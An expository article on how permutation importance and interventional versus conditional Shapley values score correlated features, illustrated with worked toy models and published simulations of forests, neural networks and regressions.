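# Marginal versus conditional perturbation when planted features are correlated

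## What are planted features, and what counts as a model's true reliance on them?

A feature importance score is a number that expresses how much one input matters to a machine-learning model's output. The model is a function that takes a value for each feature (such as a patient's age, blood pressure and waist circumference) and returns a prediction, such as the risk of death within five years. When the function is a short weighted sum, its coefficients show the role of each feature. Tree ensembles and neural networks have far too many parameters to interpret this way, so researchers estimate a feature's role by changing or withholding its value and recording what happens to the prediction or to the model's error.

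There are many ways to score features, and they often give different answers for the same model, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, counted 24 distinct algorithms for Shapley values alone. Comparing the scores with one another cannot show which is right. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, compare this to evaluating a clustering algorithm without labels, using only internal criteria. Researchers are therefore interested in planted features, where the experimenter fixes a feature's role in advance and then checks whether the score recovers it.

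The check is harder when features are correlated, meaning that the value of one helps to predict the value of the other. The usual correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Waist circumference and body mass index rise and fall together, so a dataset will contain very few people with a large waist and a low index. If a score is computed by shuffling waist measurements among patients, the model is given records of such people. A score that allows only plausible replacements must use the correlation, so its result also reflects what one feature reveals about another. Whether either effect is an error depends on what the model relies on.

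### Three meanings of "planted"

The most direct method is to write the model by hand. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks so that each network carries out one chosen operation, such as a weighted sum of its inputs. Because the weights are not learned in training, the experimenter knows exactly what function the network computes, and the coefficients give its true reliance on each input. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a score may do well on such networks but worse on real ones.

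Other experimenters plant a feature's role in the data by generating the target from only some of the features, then training a model on the result. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, did this with twelve features. The first four had coefficients 5, 5, 2 and 0 and were correlated with each other at 0.9; the next four had −5, −5, −2 and 0 and were independent; the last four had no effect. The fourth feature plays no part in the target, but the random forests (ensembles of decision trees) still used it. When the algorithm had several candidates for the first split of a tree, it chose the third and fourth features more often than the fifth and sixth, whose coefficients are as large in magnitude as any in the formula. The first split considers each feature on its own, and a feature that correlates at 0.9 with two strong predictors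 appears to be a strong predictor too. Later splits take account of earlier ones in the same branch, which reduced this advantage. Over all splits, the forests still used the fourth feature more often than the eighth, although both have a coefficient of zero.

A third practice is to add a copy of an existing feature to a dataset. In *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025) drew a million values of a feature x, made z an exact copy, and generated the label from x alone, setting it to 1 whenever x plus some noise exceeded 5. Their model, a sum of one curve per feature, learned the same curve for x and z, each carrying half the signal. This split is a design choice of the algorithm, and they mention another additive method that aims to put the whole signal on one feature. Models trained on the same data can therefore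 rely on x and z differently, so the correct importance scores depend on the model.

Copying a feature can also change its importance ranking in real data. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) reports that duplicating the top feature moved it to second or third place on two medical and wine-quality datasets, while on an online-shopping dataset it stayed first. In *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a water-monitoring dataset with five correlated copies of each of four sensor columns, tree models divided importance among the copies arbitrarily. Only the copies' summed importance was steady. Temperature and its copies together accounted for 50.1 per cent of the total under one version of Shapley values and 51.8 per cent under another.

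A little algebra shows why the data cannot settle the matter. Suppose that the target is exactly 2·x1 + x3 and that x2 is a perfect copy of x1. Then, for any number a, the function

2(1 − a)·x1 + 2a·x2 + x3

fits every row without error. At a = 0 it does not use x2. At a = 1 it uses x2 and ignores the feature that actually generated the target. If x1 and x2 have unit variance and correlate at 0.8 instead of perfectly, the data do favour a = 0, but weakly. The function is then off by 2a·(x2 − x1), which gives a mean squared error of 1.6a². A model with a = 0.1 loses 0.016, against an output variance of 5, and a mild penalty on large coefficients can outweigh that.

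*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) measures this slack by searching, among all models with low loss, for the one that relies least on a given feature and the one that relies most. Retraining alone can move a model within that range. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) found that rankings by SHAP, a widely used implementation of Shapley values, were unstable in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets when only the random seed changed. They attribute the instability to the models, since SHAP computes its values correctly for each one. They also prove that if equally good models rely on two collinear features in opposite orders, a ranking that puts one feature first for all of them misreports some of them. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports a related asymmetry in neural networks. When two features each predicted the label perfectly,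 one was always much easier to decode from the trained network than the other, though a decodable feature need not drive the output.

A known formula for the target establishes how the data were generated, but we can be sure which features a model uses only if the model is written by hand. This affects how to interpret much of the published evidence. For example, *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data* (2020) reports that SHAP importances changed significantly when two redundant and two nuisance features were added to a dataset whose labels follow a known expression. But the network with the wider input layer is a different network with its own weights, so some of the change in importances may correctly reflect a change in the model.

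### Reliance and information

A model's reliance on a feature is how much its output changes, without retraining, when the value it is given for that feature changes. This differs from information, which is whether knowing the feature helps to predict the output. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) names this distinction in its title and illustrates it with health-survey data. Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, using records of 25,535 people, and left out body mass index. Changing a person's body mass index therefore has no effect on the prediction, but someone who knows only that index can still guess the prediction better than someone who knows nothing, because the index correlates with features the model uses.

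An unused feature can be associated with the output only when the features are dependent. Dependence can also leave a feature that the model uses with no information about the output. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) uses the model x1 − x2 in one of its proofs, with x2 an exact copy of x1. The output is zero on every row the data can contain, so neither feature carries information about it. Changing x1 alone changes the output by the same amount, so the model does rely on x1, but this reliance shows only on inputs that never occur.

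How informative a feature is also depends on which other features are already known. If the target equals x1 and x2 is a noisy copy of x1, x2 helps predict the target on its own but adds nothing once x1 is known. If the target is whether two fair coin flips differ, neither flip alone helps predict it, but the two together determine it. Ewald and colleagues conclude that no single score can give insight into more than one of these associations at a time. In *xplainfi*, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) also distinguish between one fitted model, the learning algorithm that produces such models, and the process that generated the data. Reliance, as defined here, is a property of the fitted model.

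### The base model and the modified model

Two small hand-written models are enough to bring out the differences between the scores. Both take three features, each with a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The features x1 and x2 correlate at 0.8, and x3 is independent of both. The base model is

f = 2·x1 + x3,

which comes, minus two noise features, from a simulation in Gnasso (2026), *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*. Here x2 is an unused feature: the function does not depend on it at any input. It is nevertheless informative. Someone who sees only x2 would put the output at 1.6·x2, and that guess accounts for 51 per cent of the output's variance. For someone who has x1 and x3 already, x2 adds nothing.

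The modified model adds 5 to the base model's output whenever x1 and x2 differ by more than 2. The difference x1 − x2 has variance 1 + 1 − 2·0.8 = 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.63, so a gap of 2 is more than three standard deviations out. About 0.16 per cent of data points reach it, or one or two rows in a test set of a thousand. Averaged over the data, the squared difference between the two models' outputs is about 0.04, less than 1 per cent of the base model's variance, so comparing their accuracy might well not reveal the change.

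The modified model depends on x2 as a function, since moving x2 from 1 to −1.5 with x1 held at 1 adds 5 to the output. On real data, however, the extra term is almost never active, so a claim about reliance has to specify the inputs it covers. The jump of 5 is artificial, but a flexible model could plausibly behave this way, because training data do little to constrain it in regions where there are no data.

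### Marginal and conditional perturbation

For a row with x1 = 1.5, x2 = 1.3 and x3 = −0.5, both models return 2.5. Scoring the role of x1 requires replacing 1.5 with another value.

Marginal perturbation draws that value from the overall distribution of x1, without regard to the rest of the row. In practice, one takes it from another row, which is what shuffling a column does. Suppose the draw is −1.2. This is not unusual for x1 overall, since more than a tenth of rows have a value at least as low. But among rows with x2 = 1.3, x1 has a mean of 1.04 and a standard deviation of 0.6, so −1.2 is 3.7 standard deviations below the mean. The new row is an off-distribution input, a combination with little or no probability under the data.

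Conditional perturbation draws from the narrower distribution, the one centred on 1.04. A typical draw might be 0.7. (The value of x3 makes no difference to it, because x3 is independent.)

| Row | x1 | x2 | x3 | Base model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 1.3 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Marginal perturbation of x1 | −1.2 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.9 | 2.1 |
| Conditional perturbation of x1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | −0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

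Ewald and colleagues formally define both kinds of replacement so that they break the feature's direct link to the target. A marginal replacement is independent of the target and all other features, while a conditional replacement keeps the feature's relation to the other features and is independent of the target given their values. For Gaussian features with known correlations, a simple formula gives the conditional distribution. With real data, researchers have to estimate the distribution, and any errors in the estimate affect the score.

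### Shapley values

Permutation scores replace one feature while all the others keep their values. Shapley values consider every combination of present and absent features. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a firm's profit among its employees based on what each possible group of them would have earned. For a model, the features take the place of the employees, and the profits are replaced by a value function v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. This is usually computed by keeping the known values, drawing the missing ones many times, and averaging the output. The results are called interventional Shapley values if the draws are independent of the known values, and conditional Shapley values if the draws are conditional on them.

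With p features, the credit of feature j is

φ(j) = Σ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! × (v(S with j) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave j out and |S| is the number of features in S. The formula is an average. Reveal the features one at a time in random order, note how much the value changes when j arrives, and average over all orders. With three features, the change weighs 1/3 when j comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two features that can precede it when it comes second.

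The two properties that matter most for planted features are efficiency and dummy. Efficiency requires the credits to add up to the difference between the output for the row and the average output. For the row above, the base model's average is 0, so its three credits must sum to 2.5 under either value function, and raising one feature's credit lowers the combined credit of the other two. Dummy requires that a feature receive zero credit if it never changes the value of any set it joins. This formula is the only one that satisfies both properties along with symmetry (interchangeable features get equal credit) and linearity (the credits for a sum of two games are the sums of the credits). It also works when v measures predictive performance over a whole dataset instead of the output for one row, in which case the credits divide up that performance.

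The dummy property concerns the value function v, not the model. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues warn against confusing it with a later axiom of the same name, which requires zero credit for any feature the model's function does not depend on. Every Shapley value satisfies the original game-theoretic property, but the stricter axiom can fail when the values drawn for missing features depend on the known ones, because a feature the model does not use can then still change v. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that for some models with perfectly correlated features, the interventional and conditional credits differ by an arbitrary factor, so a Shapley value reported without its value function is underdetermined.

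## When does shuffling a correlated feature misstate how much the model relies on it?

Permutation importance is the simplest way to score a feature by replacing its values. Leo Breiman introduced it in 2001 for random forests, but it needs nothing except a model's predictions, so analysts now use it with every kind of model. For a fixed model and one feature, the procedure is:

1. Compute the model's average loss on a dataset, for example the mean squared difference between prediction and target.
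2. Shuffle the feature's column among the rows, leaving the target and all other columns as they are.
3. Run the same model on the altered rows and compute the average loss again.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second.
5. Repeat with new shuffles and average the results.

Breiman's original version scores each tree in the forest on the rows it did not see in training (its out-of-bag rows), then averages the scores.

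Shuffling is a marginal perturbation, so it produces off-distribution inputs when features are correlated. Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025), in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a model that predicts salary from age and experience. Shuffling experience may give a 40-year-old the 45 years of experience of a 70-year-old, and the model then predicts a salary from an impossible combination of age and experience.

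The more strongly x1 and x2 are correlated, the more shuffled rows have a gap x1 − x2 that would be rare in the real data. In the planted data, this gap has a standard deviation of 0.63. Shuffling either column makes the two features independent, and the gap then has a standard deviation of 1.41 regardless of the original correlation. The table gives the share of shuffled rows whose gap is more than three of the real data's standard deviations from the mean. Only 0.3 per cent of real rows are that far out.

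| Correlation of x1 and x2 | Standard deviation of x1 − x2 in the data | Shuffled rows with a gap beyond three of these |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 3.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 0.32 | 50% |

Whether these rows do any harm depends on what the model returns for them.

### Scores for the two planted models

Suppose the target is 2·x1 + x3 plus independent noise, and the loss is squared error. Before shuffling, the base model's only error is the noise. Shuffling x1 replaces it with an independent draw x1′, which adds the average of (2·x1′ − 2·x1)² to the loss. The difference between two independent draws with variance 1 has variance 2, so x1 scores 4 × 2 = 8. By the same reasoning, x3 scores 2. Shuffling x2 doesn't change any predictions, so x2 scores 0. These scores don't depend on the correlation between x1 and x2, and would be the same even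 if it were 0.99.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove the general result as their Theorem 1. If least squares gives feature j the coefficient β(j), the expected rise in the loss, summed over rows, is

2·β(j)² × Σ (x(i, j) − x̄(j))²,

where the sum runs over the rows i and x̄(j) is the feature's mean. Divided by the number of rows, this is twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance. The proof splits the rise in loss into two parts. One is the squared change in the prediction, which averages to the expression above. The other multiplies the change in the prediction by the model's original error, and it averages to zero because least-squares errors are uncorrelated with every feature in the data.

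The same holds for curves. When the true function is a curve in x1 plus any function of the other features, x1's score is twice the variance of the curve, a result Khan and colleagues cite from earlier work. Moving x1 in such a function has the same effect whatever the value of x2, even if the two values could never occur together.

The theorem concerns the coefficients of the fitted model, which may differ from those that generated the data. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) discusses a simulation by Ewald and colleagues in which two uninformative features were nearly identical. The fitted linear model contained 0.36·X1 − 0.36·X2, which is close to zero on real rows. If both features have variance 1, permutation importance gives each a score of 2 × 0.36², or about 0.26. Ewald and colleagues count this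 against permutation importance, while Reyero Lobo and colleagues blame the estimation of the linear model. The scores are right for the fitted model, because it uses both features.

The modified model's output jumps by 5 when the gap exceeds 2, so the effect of changing x2 depends on x1. Shuffling x2 raises the share of rows with such a gap from about 0.16 per cent to about 15.7 per cent. Each of these rows contributes a squared error of 25, so x2 scores 25 × (0.157 − 0.0016), or about 3.9. Shuffling x1 triggers the jump equally often, which adds to the 8 from its coefficient, while shuffling x3 never triggers it.

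| Feature | Base model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 8 | 11.9 |
| x2 | 0 | 3.9 |
| x3 | 2 | 2 |

### Is the score of 3.9 an error?

There is a good case that the nonzero score for x2 is correct. The modified model uses x2, by the definition of an unused feature, so a score of zero would be false. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a perfectly accurate model under squared error, permutation importance equals the mean squared change in the output when the feature is replaced. This is the model's reliance on the feature, averaged over the rows that shuffling creates. The paper also cites a proof that this average is zero only if the function does not depend on the feature. The score would be useful to someone who wants to know what happens if the sensor for x2 fails and starts sending values unrelated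 to x1, because large gaps between the two would then be common.

Shuffling arguably overstates the model's reliance on x2. In real rows, x3 affects every prediction and the term containing x2 affects almost none, yet x2's score is nearly twice x3's. The size of x2's score is also close to arbitrary. If the jump were 10 instead of 5, x2 would score about 15.6, but the model's error on real data would still be only 0.16 above the base model's.

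Both arguments are sound, but they concern different inputs. The score of 3.9 correctly measures how the function responds when x2 is drawn independently of x1, but it is badly wrong for ranking what moves predictions on the data. Because the score is a single average, it doesn't show which rows produced it. We can work that out here because we wrote the function, whereas nobody chose a trained model's output in regions with no data.

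### Trained models on a target with known coefficients

Hooker and Mentch generated ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the target

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise,

with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. They made x1 and x2 dependent through a Gaussian copula with correlation 0.9. (A Gaussian copula draws correlated Gaussian values and then reshapes each one to the desired distribution, in this case uniform.) The other features were independent. They trained random forests, neural networks with one layer of 20 hidden nodes, and linear models on 2,000 rows, and averaged the importance ranks over 50 simulated datasets.

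A uniform feature has variance 1/12, so by Theorem 1 a feature with coefficient 1 should score 0.167 per row, and x9 should score 0.24. With independent features, all three learners ranked the features correctly. At a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still did, but the forests and networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, although all five have the same coefficient, and often ranked them above x9. If x9 kept its theoretical score, x1's score would have to be inflated by more than 44 per cent to pass it. Hooker and Mentch conclude that permutation scores mislead when correlated features are combined with a flexible learner, and that neither condition alone is enough. Their 2021 version, written with Zhou, uses the same test under a narrower title, *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.

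Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the test, again with 2,000 rows and 50 replications. At a correlation of 0.9, the scores of x1 and x2 rose in the random forest but stayed close to their independent values in the linear model and the neural network. The network's mean squared error on new data was about 0.01, compared with 0.12 for the forest. Because 0.01 is the variance of the noise, the network had recovered the linear formula almost exactly. A network that close to linear can make only small errors in the corners of the input space that lack training data. The type of learner therefore doesn't by itself determine whether correlation inflates the scores, since two sets of networks trained on the same formula behaved differently.

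Borgonovo and colleagues judge these results by a different standard from the one used here. They take the correct score of x1 at a correlation of 0.9 to be 0.033, the value that the true formula would give if the shuffle were restricted to plausible replacements. By that standard, the linear model's unrestricted score of about 0.167 is also wrong. By Theorem 1, however, that score correctly measures how far the output moves when x1 alone moves, so only the forest's additional rise needs an explanation.

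### How trees fill an empty corner

Hooker and Mentch isolate the cause in a smaller experiment. The target is x1 plus a little noise and does not depend on x2, but a copula again links the two features with correlation 0.9. They trained 100 random forests, each on 200 rows. Where there were data, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on x1. In the two empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, the predictions also varied with x2. Shuffling x2 moves many rows into these corners, so x2 appears important.

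This follows from how trees predict. A regression tree divides the feature space into rectangular leaves and returns the average target of the training rows in each leaf. A leaf that covers an empty corner must extend far enough to include some training rows. Consider the point x1 = 0.9, x2 = 0.1, where the correct prediction is 0.9. If its leaf extends upwards, to rows where both features are high, the tree returns about 0.9. If the leaf extends to the left, to rows where both are low, the tree returns about 0.1. Leaves of the second kind come from splits on x2, which are common because each split in a forest is chosen from a random subset of the features, and x2 is a good substitute when x1 is not in the subset. Hooker and Mentch note that nearly every training row could share a leaf with such a point in some tree.

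Suppose half the trees go each way, so the forest returns 0.5. For a real row with both features at 0.9, shuffling x2 to 0.1 changes the prediction from 0.9 to 0.5, a squared change of 0.16 when it should be 0. For a real row with both features at 0.1, shuffling x1 to 0.9 changes the prediction from 0.1 to 0.5, which is again a squared change of 0.16 when it should be 0.64. The scores therefore overstate the irrelevant feature and understate the relevant one, relative to the formula behind the data. They are still accurate for the forest itself, because its output does respond to x2 in the corners. This is the same problem as with the modified model, except that here the training algorithm produced the extra term.

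The same arithmetic does not explain the ten-feature test, where x1 and x2 have equal coefficients. Ignoring the other features, the correct prediction at x1 = 0.9, x2 = 0.1 is 1.0. Half the trees predict 1.8 and half predict 0.2, so their average is correct. Hooker and Mentch acknowledge this gap and offer a further explanation. Because x1 and x2 rise together, they carry a strong joint signal, and the forest splits on them more often. Forest predictions commonly flatten near the ends of a feature's range because the outermost leaves average over rows further in, and frequent splits reduce this flattening. On this account, x1 outranks x3 partly because the forest's response to x1 is less flattened. That part of the difference is a real property of the fitted forest, not an error in the importance score.

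Breiman's tree-by-tree version can also overstate the error after shuffling. Suppose a row has both features at 0.1 and a target of 0.2, and x1 is shuffled to 0.9. The forest as a whole predicts 1.0, which matches the true function and gives a squared error of 0.64. When the trees are scored separately, half predict 0.2, with no error, and half predict 1.8, with a squared error of 2.56. The average is 1.28, twice the correct value. This may be one reason Hooker and Mentch found that the inflation at small sample sizes was especially marked in the out-of-bag scores.

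### How neural networks vary away from the data

Neural networks, which have no leaves, make a different kind of error in the corners. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on the same two-feature problem and found that their predictions differed little near the data but greatly away from it. They compare this to fitting a high-degree polynomial, which can follow the data closely and swing widely outside their range.

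Variation in a network's predictions at shuffled points raises the score even if the predictions are right on average. If the prediction at a shuffled point equals the correct value plus an error with mean 0 and variance s², the expected squared change is larger by s². This happens for every correlated feature, including one that the target does not depend on. Averaging the predictions of many networks before scoring reduces this excess to the extent that their errors are independent, but averaging their scores does not, since each score includes its own s².

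### Correlation and sample size

In a further simulation, Hooker and Mentch tried seven correlations from 0 to 0.9 and six sample sizes from 100 to 5,000. They lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8, equal to that of x8, so the three features should share an average rank of 4, counting from the least important. In small samples, any correlation made x1 and x2 look more important than x3, x4 and x5, whose coefficients are larger. This error disappeared in larger samples when the correlation was weak, but only shrank when it was strong, with the average rank of x1 and x2 never falling below 5.

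Khan and colleagues trained XGBoost, an algorithm that builds trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, on up to 50,000 rows. Two of their features, X5 and X1, have a true permutation score of 8, like x1 in the base model. X5 has a constant slope of −2. X1 is harder to learn because its slope is either 2 or −2, depending on another feature that records a coin flip. The table gives average scores from 200 simulations.

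| Training rows | X5, independent | X5, correlated with X1 at 0.9 | X1, independent | X1, correlated with X5 at 0.9 | X1, predictable from five features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.19 | 3.05 | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 7.25 | 8.14 | 4.39 | 1.80 | 1.26 |
| 5,000 | 7.81 | 9.66 | 6.79 | 2.27 | 1.41 |
| 10,000 | 7.95 | 9.16 | 7.41 | 3.21 | 1.81 |
| 50,000 | 8.07 | 8.15 | 7.90 | 5.55 | 2.84 |

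The same correlation pushed one score up and the other down. Khan and colleagues explain this by decomposing the measured score as

true score + extra error at shuffled points − shortfall.

The extra error is how much larger the model's squared bias and variance are on shuffled rows than on real ones. The shortfall is twice the average product of how much the true function changes when the feature is shuffled and how far the model's prediction falls short of the new value. At 5,000 rows, the extra error is about 2.3 for both features. The shortfall is 0.6 for X5, which gives a score near 9.7, and 8.0 for X1, which gives a score near 2.3. A tree model given, for example, a 40-year-old with 45 years of experience may well predict close to the average salary of 40-year-olds, which would make experience appear to matter little.

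The last column of the table shows that checking correlations pair by pair can miss the problem. In that scenario, five other features jointly explain 93 per cent of the variance of X1, although none of them correlates with it at more than 0.5. The understatement is worse than with a single partner correlated at 0.9, and a large understatement remains even with 50,000 rows. Khan and colleagues suggest predicting each feature from all the others and treating a high share of explained variance as a sign that its permutation score may be biased. They also fitted a regression with the correct functional form, and its scores were close to unbiased in every scenario and at every sample size. Shuffling produced the same impossible rows for this regression, but it extrapolated to them correctly.

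These figures concern features that matter to the target. Reyero Lobo and colleagues are more optimistic about features that do not. They argue that training filters out a feature that adds nothing to the others, because the best possible predictor does not depend on it. With enough data, a good learner should then hardly respond to that feature anywhere, including in the empty regions. They tested a dozen standard learners, a combination of these and a recent neural model for tables on simulated problems with correlations of up to 0.9. Irrelevant features generally received negligible permutation scores. Ordinary neural networks and nearest-neighbour models gave them small positive scores in some highly correlated settings, still far below those of the relevant features.

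This is evidence against the idea that permutation importance routinely credits irrelevant features, but it is weaker than it looks because their plots show the mean score over all irrelevant features. In one plotted problem, 93 of 100 features are irrelevant and many of those are almost uncorrelated with any relevant feature, so the mean could hide a few inflated scores. In another, the features are independent. Hooker and Mentch tested forests under much harder conditions, with 200 rows and a single irrelevant feature correlated at 0.9 with the only relevant one.

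The two groups also disagree about real data. On hourly bicycle rentals, Hooker and Mentch found that temperature ranked high by out-of-bag permutation but low when they retrained the forest after shuffling. They warn that a selection based on permutation might keep temperature and discard the year. On rental data from the same source, Reyero Lobo and colleagues found that the year scored near zero by both permutation and retraining, and they argue that it is unimportant. The year was not a planted feature, so there is no known answer to check these scores against. Reyero Lobo and colleagues accept that their conclusion may be wrong. They also tested an artificial feature that correlated at 0.9 with a combination of the real features but had no additional relationship to rentals, and its permutation score was zero.

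### How far the learner extrapolates

The largest error in measured reliance comes from a linear regression, a type of model that many people would consider interpretable. Borgonovo and colleagues trained three models on the Boston Housing data, which have 506 entries with 13 features and a house value as the target. The models were a random forest, a neural network with two layers of seven neurons, and a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. The regression was the most accurate, explaining about 92 per cent of the variance in the test data.

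In the regression, ordinary permutation ranked ZN, the share of residential land zoned for large plots, as the most important feature, with a score of about 220. The crime rate scored about 95. When Borgonovo and colleagues restricted the shuffle to values compatible with the other features, ZN fell to 0.72 and the crime rate to 0.65, and the property-tax rate and highway access became the most important features. A second way of restricting the shuffle gave ZN a score of 54, so its corrected score is uncertain.

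Restriction lowers the score of any used feature that correlates with others, so a fall in the score does not prove that extrapolation was the cause. In the ten-feature test, restriction cut the score of x1 fivefold for an exactly linear formula. There is better evidence of extrapolation for ZN. A model that always predicted the mean house value would have a mean squared error of about 84, the variance of house values in the data, and shuffling ZN raises the regression's error to more than twice that. Borgonovo and colleagues also plotted the distribution of the regression's predictions, and the shuffle produced a long tail of extreme values that disappeared under restriction. A likely reason is that the regression contains large product terms that offset each other on real rows, as the two halves of 0.36·X1 − 0.36·X2 do, but not when one feature changes alone.

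The random forest's scores changed much less under restriction. A forest's prediction is an average of training targets, so it stays within their range for any input, whereas a sum of products has no such limit. In the ten-feature test, however, the forest had the inflated scores. The linear model was unaffected because the target was linear, so its predictions remained correct in regions without data. The neural network on the housing data falls in between. Its unrestricted score for access to highways was about four times the restricted one, but redundancy among the features could produce that gap without any extrapolation error.

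## What do interventional Shapley values do with combinations that never occur?

Permutation importance changes one column at a time. Interventional Shapley values mix rows more thoroughly, because they need an output for every set of known features. For a row x and a set S of known features, the interventional value function is

v(S) = E[f(x(S), X(rest))].

Here x(S) is the set of known values, and X(rest) is the set of missing features, drawn from their joint distribution without conditioning on x(S). In practice, the analyst takes a background dataset, overwrites the columns in S with the values from x, runs the model on every altered row and averages the outputs.

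Take the row (1.5, 1.3, −0.5) from earlier and a single background row, (−1.2, −0.9, 0.4). Both are ordinary rows. With three features there are eight sets, which produce these inputs:

| Known features | x1 | x2 | x3 | Base model | Modified model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | −0.9 | 0.4 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| x1 | 1.5 | −0.9 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 8.4 |
| x2 | −1.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 | −2.0 | 3.0 |
| x3 | −1.2 | −0.9 | −0.5 | −2.9 | −2.9 |
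| x1, x2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| x1, x3 | 1.5 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| x2, x3 | −1.2 | 1.3 | −0.5 | −2.9 | 2.1 |
| All | 1.5 | 1.3 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Four of the eight inputs are hybrids that take x1 from one row and x2 from the other. Their gaps, 2.4 and −2.5, are nearly four standard deviations from the mean gap in the real data, and the modified model adds 5 to each of them. The other four inputs are plausible. When x1 and x2 are both missing, they come from the same background row, so they stay correlated with each other and lose only their connection to the known features.

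One variant also breaks the correlation among the missing features, by drawing each from a different row. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, call this variant "Joint-Marginal" and the ordinary version "Marginal". These names are easy to misread, because the ordinary version draws the missing features jointly. With separate draws, even the empty set produces off-distribution inputs. The modified model's starting value v(∅) rises from 0.008, its average output on real rows, to 0.79, because 15.7 per cent of independently drawn pairs have a gap above 2.

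### Why an unused feature gets zero

The hybrids do not distort the credits for the base model. When x1 becomes known, its term changes from the average of 2·X1, which is 0, to 2·x1, and this change is the same whichever other features are already known. Therefore, x1 receives a credit of 2·x1, x2 receives 0, and x3 receives its own value, regardless of the correlation. For the row above, the credits are 3, 0 and −0.5, which add up to the output of 2.5.

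In any linear model, a feature's credit is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019, *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*). A feature whose value equals its mean gets no credit, however large its coefficient, so a zero for one row does not show that the model ignores the feature. Two features with equal coefficients and equal values can also get different credits if their means differ. Other researchers had called this a failure of symmetry, but Janzing and colleagues think it is reasonable because the credits explain why an output differs from the average, and a value further from its mean contributes more to that difference.

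Any feature that a model does not depend on, like x2, gets zero credit, whether or not the model is linear. Let j be such a feature of a model f, and let S be any set of features without j. To compute v(S), the analyst fills in j and the other missing features from each background row. To compute v(S with j), the analyst fills in the other missing features from the same rows but uses x's own value for j. For each row, the two inputs differ only in j, so f returns the same output for both. The averages are therefore equal, so adding j to a set never changes its value, and by the dummy property j gets zero credit.

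The proof does not assume anything about correlation, and it holds exactly for a finite background dataset. It also covers the variant with separate draws, but not conditional draws, because those can change when j becomes known.

In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues value this property for debugging. If body mass index and weight are correlated, interventional credits can still show which of the two a model uses. The property ensures that a feature the function never uses gets no credit, but it doesn't limit how much credit goes to a feature that the function uses only where there are no data.

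### The causal argument for not conditioning

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, defined its value function with conditional expectations. These are hard to compute, so they assumed independent features and used the interventional average as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional expectations more accurately. Janzing and colleagues argued that this was a mistake because the interventional average was already the right quantity.

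Their argument distinguishes the real features of a person or object from the numbers entered into the program. The two normally match, but the program's output depends only on the numbers, and an analyst can change one number without changing anything in the world. For example, typing a different waist measurement into a mortality model changes neither the patient's body mass index nor the figure entered for it.

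In the language of causal inference, typing in a value is an intervention, which Judea Pearl's notation writes as do(X = x). An intervention differs from an observation. Observing a large waist is evidence of a high body mass index, so the expected output given that observation includes the effect of the index as well. Setting the waist input to a large value carries no such evidence. It cuts the link between that input and the others, while the others keep their usual relations among themselves. The expected output after setting the features in S is therefore

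E[f(X) | do(X(S) = x(S))] = E[f(x(S), X(rest))],

which is the interventional value function. The derivation needs no knowledge of how waist and body mass index affect each other in the body, because the only causal relation involved is the one from the program's inputs to its output. Janzing and colleagues add a two-feature example in which conditioning credits an unused feature.

They also tested the two value functions on linear models, taking coefficient × (value − mean) as the correct credit. In simulations with three and ten correlated Gaussian features, the interventional credits had smaller errors and were most precise for features with a coefficient of zero. Results were similar for linear models fitted to smartphone-sensor data, where each model predicted one randomly chosen feature from three others. These tests add little to the argument, because the formula used as the standard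 is the interventional Shapley value of a linear model, so the interventional credits could differ from it only through sampling error. Since the models were linear, they also could not behave unusually on the hybrid inputs.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, accepts the causal argument and addresses the hybrids. If the features are age and whether someone has a driving licence, some hybrids will be children with licences. Rozenfeld attributes the resulting problems to sparse data or to models that extrapolate poorly. He considers them practical difficulties that can often be at least partly fixed, but he considers conditioning unsound in principle.

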